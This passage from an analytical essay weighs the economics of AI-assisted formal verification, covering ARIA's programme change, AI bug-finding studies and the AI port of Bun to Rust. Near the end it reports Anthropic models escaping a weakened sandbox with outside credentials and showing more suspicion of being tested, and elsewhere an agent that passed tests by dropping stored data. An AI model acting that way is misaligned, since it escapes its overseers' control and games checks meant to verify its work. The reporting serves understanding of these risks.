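| 2 | 10 | 1.5 | × 13 | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | × 2.7 | 4.7 years |

If spending doubles and code grows fivefold each year, the cost of verification has to fall by a factor of more than 2.5 a year for the verified share of code to rise. Code growth (g) is about 4.5 in favourable conditions, based on the firm's figures, so 5 is a demanding test. Spending growth (b) could be well above 2. Once the firm's managers wanted AI tools, its spending on Claude Code rose 20-fold in nine months, from a very low base.

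The assumption that c stays constant is the least reliable, because the ceiling on savings applies here too. If people still do a tenth of the original work and the price of AI's part falls tenfold every year, the total cost falls 5.3-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and hardly at all after that. With b = 2 and g = 5, the verified share rises from 0.01% to 0.021% in the first year, then falls to 0.015% in the second and 0.006% in the third.

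How soon this happens depends on the requirement. One general definition of memory safety or freedom from crashes works for every program, so verifying these properties can take almost no human work, and the cost can keep falling for years. For a new product with its own rules, someone has to write and read a new specification. The verified share could therefore rise quickly for crashes and memory errors while falling for everything else.

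The share of all new code is also a crude target, because most code matters little, while a few operating systems, browsers and cryptographic libraries run underneath nearly everything. Ammann points out that hardening one such component protects thousands of systems that depend on it. The code in these components probably also changes more slowly than average. The last two rows of the table show that when g is 1.5, the share rises even if the cost only halves each year.

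AI adds the most code where verification is less convenient. Adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in the firm's repositories created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. New code is in principle the best to verify, since programmers can write it with the proof in mind. But the firm's newer services are in TypeScript, Python and Go, while the large verification projects of 2026 dealt with Rust code or compiled programs.

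### How earlier forecasts turned out

In a 2024 reply to Dickson, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026. He believed this would "open the floodgates" for safety and other applications.

The experts were right about the date, and if anything too cautious. By November 2026 AI systems had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. The expected surge in verified software has only partly arrived. Several teams verified widely used software, but nearly all of this work either covered cryptographic code or proved that programs don't crash. Omohundro was mainly hoping for secure infrastructure, including the hardware that AI runs on, and there has been much less progress on that.

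Another participant in the same exchange was more sceptical and has also been mostly right so far. They thought that proving everything a program should do was not yet practical but was within reach of existing techniques. They also thought that no known technique could prove that a program would never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server through a series of ordinary-looking requests. The proof about Signal's code fits the first claim, and no result from 2026 contradicts the second.

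Kleppmann's forecast from December 2025 has three parts:

- *Verification is about to become vastly cheaper.* This came true within a year for code that has a clear standard.
- *Proof writing will become fully automatic in the next few years.* This is ahead of schedule. CryptoProver ran for 11.4 hours on curve25519-dalek and needed people only to set it up, though they did a lot of setting up.
- *Verification will go mainstream in the foreseeable future.* This hasn't happened, and the forecast has no date by which it could fail.

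Kleppmann also suspected that the limiting factor would soon be culture rather than technology, because engineers would have to realise that formal methods had become practical. The firm in the study is a fair test of this because it was keen on AI and had money to spend, and it turned to AI reviewers, which need no specification. Culture may be part of the reason, but a company that can't say formally what its product should do has little use for a proof, even if its engineers are open to formal methods.

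### ARIA changes course

ARIA had to make funding decisions based on a forecast of this kind. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme originally planned to give £18 million to one non-profit to train AI for the programme's verification tools. Up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to write full proposals.

In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple says he told the agency's chief technology officer, shortly before applications closed, that he would probably choose none of the applicants because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the relevant skills soon anyway. The officer asked why they didn't stop the competition right then, and Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed that they should.

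That decision looks good a year later. The Aria prover and CryptoProver both run on general models that anyone can buy, with no special training for proofs. If the non-profit had begun training a specialist model in early 2026, that model would have had to compete with them.

The programme then dropped a second call for proposals, which would have applied its methods to physical systems such as energy networks. The original aim was to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy powerful AI than an open chat service. Ammann's programme says on its website that this aim assumed companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that rapid progress had proved the assumption wrong. By May 2026 the programme had also lowered its expectations of an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers.

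Cybersecurity replaced both plans. Dalrymple changed the focus because AI now seemed likely to change society sooner, which left the programme less time to make a difference, and because results come back much faster in information technology. He also wanted tools that would let people properly oversee AI systems as those systems take on longer research projects by themselves. In October 2026 the programme was funding eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It continues to accept proposals from teams that work in eight-week sprints while a separate team attacks what they build, as Ammann's programme announced by December. Short sprints make sense when the tools change so fast. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows by more than a third in eight weeks.

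The programme has moved money towards software, where proofs were already succeeding, and away from physical systems, where the bet on world models most needs testing. Theoretical work on modelling continues, and the physical projects already under way, including one on supply chains for medicines, will run to their planned end. But it will take longer to find out whether AI can help to guarantee anything about a power grid. ARIA was right that AI would supply the proving skills, but the same progress brought forward the problems ARIA had hoped to prevent.

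Ammann also notes that how much AI agents can help the programme depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, and she lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. This matters most for specifications, because a kernel would not catch a dishonest suggestion there.

### Does AI progress help proofs as much as attacks?

The same general AI models write code, prove things about it and look for ways to break it, so a model that improves at one of these tasks usually improves at the others. In the model above, a better AI raises both c and g. If it raised them equally, the verified share would grow only as fast as spending.

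There is a good argument that proving gains more. A kernel clearly accepts or rejects every attempt an AI model makes, so proofs are excellent training material. Dalrymple expects AI companies to want ARIA's tools for this reason, since they always need new and difficult tasks to train on. He adds that a kernel is much harder to fool than a set of tests. Each new model trained this way would make the tools more useful.

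Attackers have much the same advantage. Ammann's letter describes a talk by Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, about how the company's models found bugs in well-known software. A short script had the model go through the files one at a time, look for a flaw that an attacker could use, and test whether the attack succeeded, with occasional guidance from an expert. Like a prover, the model repeatedly makes an attempt and has it checked automatically, but it needs no specification because running the attack shows whether it works. The models reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed through 27 years of careful auditing.

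Defenders can use the same script, and Ammann thinks they should. She estimates that better bug-finding helps both sides about equally, but defenders also have to install the repairs, which takes time on systems that can't easily go offline. The average number of known but unrepaired holes is the rate at which people find them multiplied by the time each repair takes. If people find 100 holes a year and each takes 30 days to repair, about eight are open on average. If AI helps them find ten times as many and repairs still take 30 days, about 82 are open.

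The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world shut down their websites on 22 October 2026 while they protected themselves against critical flaws that AI models had found in PHP. Finding the flaws had become quicker, but many of the people who had to deal with them could only take their sites offline.

A proof removes a whole class of bugs at once from the part of the program it covers, so searching faster doesn't help an attacker find one there. Ammann compares the effort she wants to the work before the year 2000, when thousands of teams repaired software that couldn't handle the new date. The comparison fits the scale of the work, but those teams had a known deadline, and nobody knows when this work must be finished.

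But an attacker can choose where to attack and needs only one way in. If a system has ten programs that accept messages from the internet and nine of them are verified, the attacker will target the tenth. Verifying nine-tenths of the code could then bring much less than nine-tenths of the benefit. It makes sense to start by verifying a component that every message has to pass through.

That is the thinking behind the project Dalrymple favoured in 2025, a verified firewall to protect connections over the internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to have dedicated wires for such connections, but many now use the internet. A firewall is small, its rules are fairly easy to state, and it can go in front of old equipment without replacing it. It would still let through an attacker who had stolen an operator's password, because the proof doesn't establish who is using the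 password.

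## Will unverified systems be too entrenched to replace?

A verified firewall can protect an old control system, but the system behind it stays unverified. Replacing that system has a cost of its own, which the first section's test of affordability left out. Call it S. It covers rewriting the code, moving users to the new version and getting any approvals again. A verified replacement is worth buying only if

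C + S < (p₀ − p₁) × L

In the earlier example, cutting the probability of a £50 million failure from 2% to 0.5% was worth £750,000. A £200,000 proof is worth buying if the owner can add it to the existing system. If the owner first has to spend £600,000 on switching, the total is £800,000, so it's cheaper to keep the old system and accept the risk. Such a system is entrenched, meaning that replacing it costs more than it seems worth. A cheaper proof lowers C but doesn't reduce the switching cost, S.

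### Why old systems stay in use

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is a good example because its creator, Jarred Sumner, has described the costs in detail. Until 2026 most of it was written in Zig, a language in which programmers free memory by hand. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) lists many crashes and memory leaks, some of which come from the way JavaScript itself works. For example, a JavaScript object can carry a function called valueOf, which runs when the system converts the object to a number. Suppose a program asks Bun to copy part of a block of memory and gives such an object as the starting position. Bun checks the size of the block and then converts the position to a number. If valueOf shrinks the block during that conversion, the copy reads past the block's end.

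A proof that the copy is safe needs invariants that hold no matter what third-party code does partway through. Bun can't drop the feature, because it would no longer run ordinary JavaScript.

Other products, including Claude Code, depend on Bun, which people download more than 22 million times a month. Sumner estimates that rewriting it by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. At the salary implied by seL4's budget, that is about $420,000, which many companies could afford. But the team couldn't have fixed bugs or security holes during the rewrite, so the realistic choice was to "do nothing and keep fixing the bugs".

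Approval rules rarely reward a proof. According to Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, many companies that scanned their software with Anthropic's Mythos models had already passed audits for handling card payments or health records, yet the models could still find 10,000 or more flaws. The blog doesn't name these companies, but it quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that Anthropic had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems. If software with thousands of flaws can pass an audit, the audit gives its owner no reason to pay for a proof.

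Most buyers don't ask for verified systems. Wayne (2019), in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, found that people usually say proof is too expensive or that a website isn't an aeroplane. Wayne thought both answers were partly true but that neither explained much. Proof is now much cheaper, but the advice to buyers is still cautious. The software consultancy Thoughtworks, in its guide *Formal verification*, suggests that organisations verify only their most critical components. It lists TLA+ as a tool to assess rather than adopt, although it notes that coding agents have made TLA+ cheaper to use.

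### Cheap bug-finding as a rival to proof

AI bug-finding competes strongly with proof because it works on the code a company already has, so S is almost zero. It also makes a proof less valuable. If a bug-finder cuts the probability of failure in the example from 2% to 1%, a guarantee that lowers it to 0.5% is worth only £250,000. The proof costs £200,000, which leaves £50,000 to cover switching.

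Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) tests how well AI finds logic bugs, which are errors that make a program break a rule about how it should behave. For example, a compression program might silently lose the last byte of a file. Most automatic tools miss this bug because the program doesn't crash.

The researchers took 21 known bugs, nine of them in the database SQLite and the rest in three libraries for images and compression. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each repair. The model scored a bug if it supplied an input on which the old and repaired versions behaved differently. In the blind trials it had only the code, while in the informed trials it also had the rule that the bug broke. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* gives the results:

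| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AI code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution driven by AI | 0 | 13 found by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the tool |

The simplest methods worked best. In the code review, the model suggests possible faults and tests for them. In an informal proof, it writes an argument in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules, and a step that doesn't hold up points to a bug. Symbolic execution uses a tool that works out which inputs would send a program down a given path.

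There were only 21 bugs, so the difference between 20 and 21 is too small to matter, but the difference between 11 and 20 is large. Mythos 5 found nearly every violation when it was given the rule, but only about half when it had to infer the rule from code that broke it. A written rule is therefore useful even if nobody proves anything with it. The trials that supplied the rule probably exaggerate its value, though, because the researchers knew which rule each bug broke and gave the model that one. A company that writes its rules in advance may leave out the one it needs.

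The study gives companies a good reason to write rules down, but it may also tempt them to stop short of a proof. Once proof search is cheap, writing the rules is a large part of the cost of a guarantee. A company that has written them can give them to a bug-finder and get much of the benefit straight away. A proof would add the assurance that no violation of those rules remains.

Searching for bugs can't show that none remain, and newer models keep finding more. In blind code review, Claude Opus 4.5 found five of the 21 bugs and Mythos 5.2 found 15. A company that relied on Opus 4.5 would have missed at least ten bugs that someone using Mythos 5.2 could find. Some of the improvement may come from memory, because recent models could describe most of the older bugs without seeing the code. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

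Mozilla has had a similar experience with its browser, Firefox. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says each round of checks with Claude has left fewer and subtler bugs. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures.

Someone also has to confirm and fix the bugs that the models find. By 22 May 2026, people had reviewed about 1,900 of the 23,019 suspected bugs that Mythos had found, and 97 fixes had reached the affected projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

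Some companies now use the methods of formal verification mainly to find bugs. CNA's *Amazon's AWS unveils new software bugfinder at annual conference* describes Project C2, which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced on 30 November 2026. A customer gives C2 a link to some code and a sentence or two about the bugs to look for, and C2 searches with the help of mathematical proofs and logic. AWS says C2 has found about 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects, including bugs that language models miss.

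Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's software kits into Lean and got 16 sets of repairs from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome this but point out that it doesn't show the code is correct, because nobody has established that the Lean version matches the program. They work for a company that sells verification, but their objection is sound.

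According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson, whose company Antithesis found defects in code it had already paid to verify, also points to hardware failures and users' mistakes, which a proof doesn't prevent. These are better reasons to test verified software than to skip verification.

### Rewriting software has become cheap

The cost of switching is falling too. In May 2026 Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, or 31 cents a line.

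Sumner could check the result because Bun's tests are written in a different language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new version unchanged. They make over a million checks, and Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, but Willison confirmed that the copy of Claude Code on his computer contained the Rust version.

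A million checks did not catch every error in the port, which introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, but Rust leaves one kind of assertion out of the version users get, so any work done inside it is silently skipped.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a harder benchmark, developed with METR, in which a model must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The first results came out in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The best attempts passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

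The models may have seen the original programs in training. Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, and every model failed to rebuild the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. But progress has been quick. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and models stronger than Opus 4.7 have come out since.

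These results weaken entrenchment most for programs with thorough tests. Where tests are poor, the old program may be the only record of what users rely on.

### Can a rewrite arrive with proofs?

The Bun port brought one guarantee, the memory safety that Rust's compiler enforces. This guarantee doesn't cover blocks marked "unsafe", which hold about 4% of Bun's Rust code, or the large C and C++ libraries that Bun still relies on. It also depends on the compiler being correct. Anthropic's bug-finding study showed that the Rust compiler could accept entirely "safe" code that accessed freed memory, a flaw that Rust's maintainers were still repairing in December.

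At $3 a line, a typical price for AI-verified cryptographic code, proving that Bun's 535,496 lines behave correctly would cost about $1.6 million, ten times as much as the port. Bun also has no specification to prove it against. Requiring the new version to behave exactly like the old one would preserve the crashes that Sumner wanted to remove, so someone would have to separate the behaviour users need from the bugs.

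AI can't yet reliably write formal descriptions of existing systems. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to formally describe how etcd, a database that coordinates servers, implements a protocol called Raft. Claude essentially reproduced the description from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's implementation. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

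Small programs can already come with proofs. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of lean-zip, a new Lean implementation of a common compression format, whose developers proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. Lorica, who had interviewed de Moura, suggests that such proofs could speed up AI programming. A coding agent once made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and it passed the tests. If the agent had needed to prove that the database kept its data, the proof checker would have rejected that shortcut but left the agent free to try others. If proofs do speed up AI programming, companies would have a reason other than safety to pay for them.

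Owners can sometimes avoid the rewrite. Anthropic and Theorem proved properties of the existing compiled code of 123 libraries, so S was almost zero wherever the proof exposed no bug. This works for general requirements such as freedom from crashes.

### Who already pays for proof?

Companies use formal verification where a failure is expensive for them and difficult to undo. Chip makers are the clearest case, because nobody can repair a circuit with a software update. A flaw in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium chip, discovered in 1994, cost the company $475 million.

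Smart contracts are similar, since they hold money that a thief can take directly, and their owners often can't change them once they are running. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes proofs about software for the Monad blockchain that took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025 and would probably take far less now. Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum, considers proof an important defence against attacks, though he doesn't expect it to solve every problem.

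Cryptographic libraries, such as those of Apple and Signal, also have the advantage of short, stable specifications. Cloud companies have more complicated software, so they often verify designs instead of code. AWS, for example, used TLA+ to check how its DynamoDB database copies data and recovers from faults.

Official rules create little extra demand for verified systems. Common Criteria, the international standard for certifying the security of IT products, requires formal proofs only at its highest levels, and those proofs cover the security rules and the design, not the code. Aviation standards allow developers to replace some tests of flight software with formal methods but don't require it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to test and review the security of their products, which they can do without formal proofs.

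No law in force in 2026 appears to require a machine-checked proof for ordinary software, and no insurer is widely known to require one. An insurer could offer a lower premium for verified systems, but it would need records of how often they fail compared with unverified ones. Those records don't exist yet, because most of the large AI-written proofs are only months old.

### AI agents may have no verified substitute

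Ordinary software, such as a compression library, can be replaced by a verified version without its users noticing. The AI agents that now write and review code can't be replaced this way, because nobody knows how to state formally what they should do or how to prove that a network of their size does it. A company that insisted on verified systems would have to go back to people or to much narrower programs, so S would include the value of everything the agents do that those alternatives can't. AI is making S smaller for ordinary software, but S for agents grows as they become more useful.

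Companies may also come to need agents to maintain the software that agents write. Sumner's port added about a million lines, which would take one person more than five years to read at 100 lines an hour. He had Claude follow the structure of the old code closely, partly so that his team could still maintain the result. A less careful company could end up with software that only its agents can maintain.

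Competition makes companies unlikely to give up useful agents unilaterally, and Ammann's programme no longer relies on a timely international agreement to run powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers.

The software around an agent is easier to replace than the agent. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 tasks in a sandbox, a sealed environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks required the models to escape it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, and Mythos 5.2 still did so in 3.1%, or about 56 tasks. Buyers may decide this improvement is good enough, as they may with bug-finding. Help Net Security also reports that suspicions of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

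A verified sandbox would block such escapes if its specification covered every way out, and a company could install one without giving up its agents. But an agent that handles the company's email could still send a confidential file to the wrong person without leaving the sandbox.
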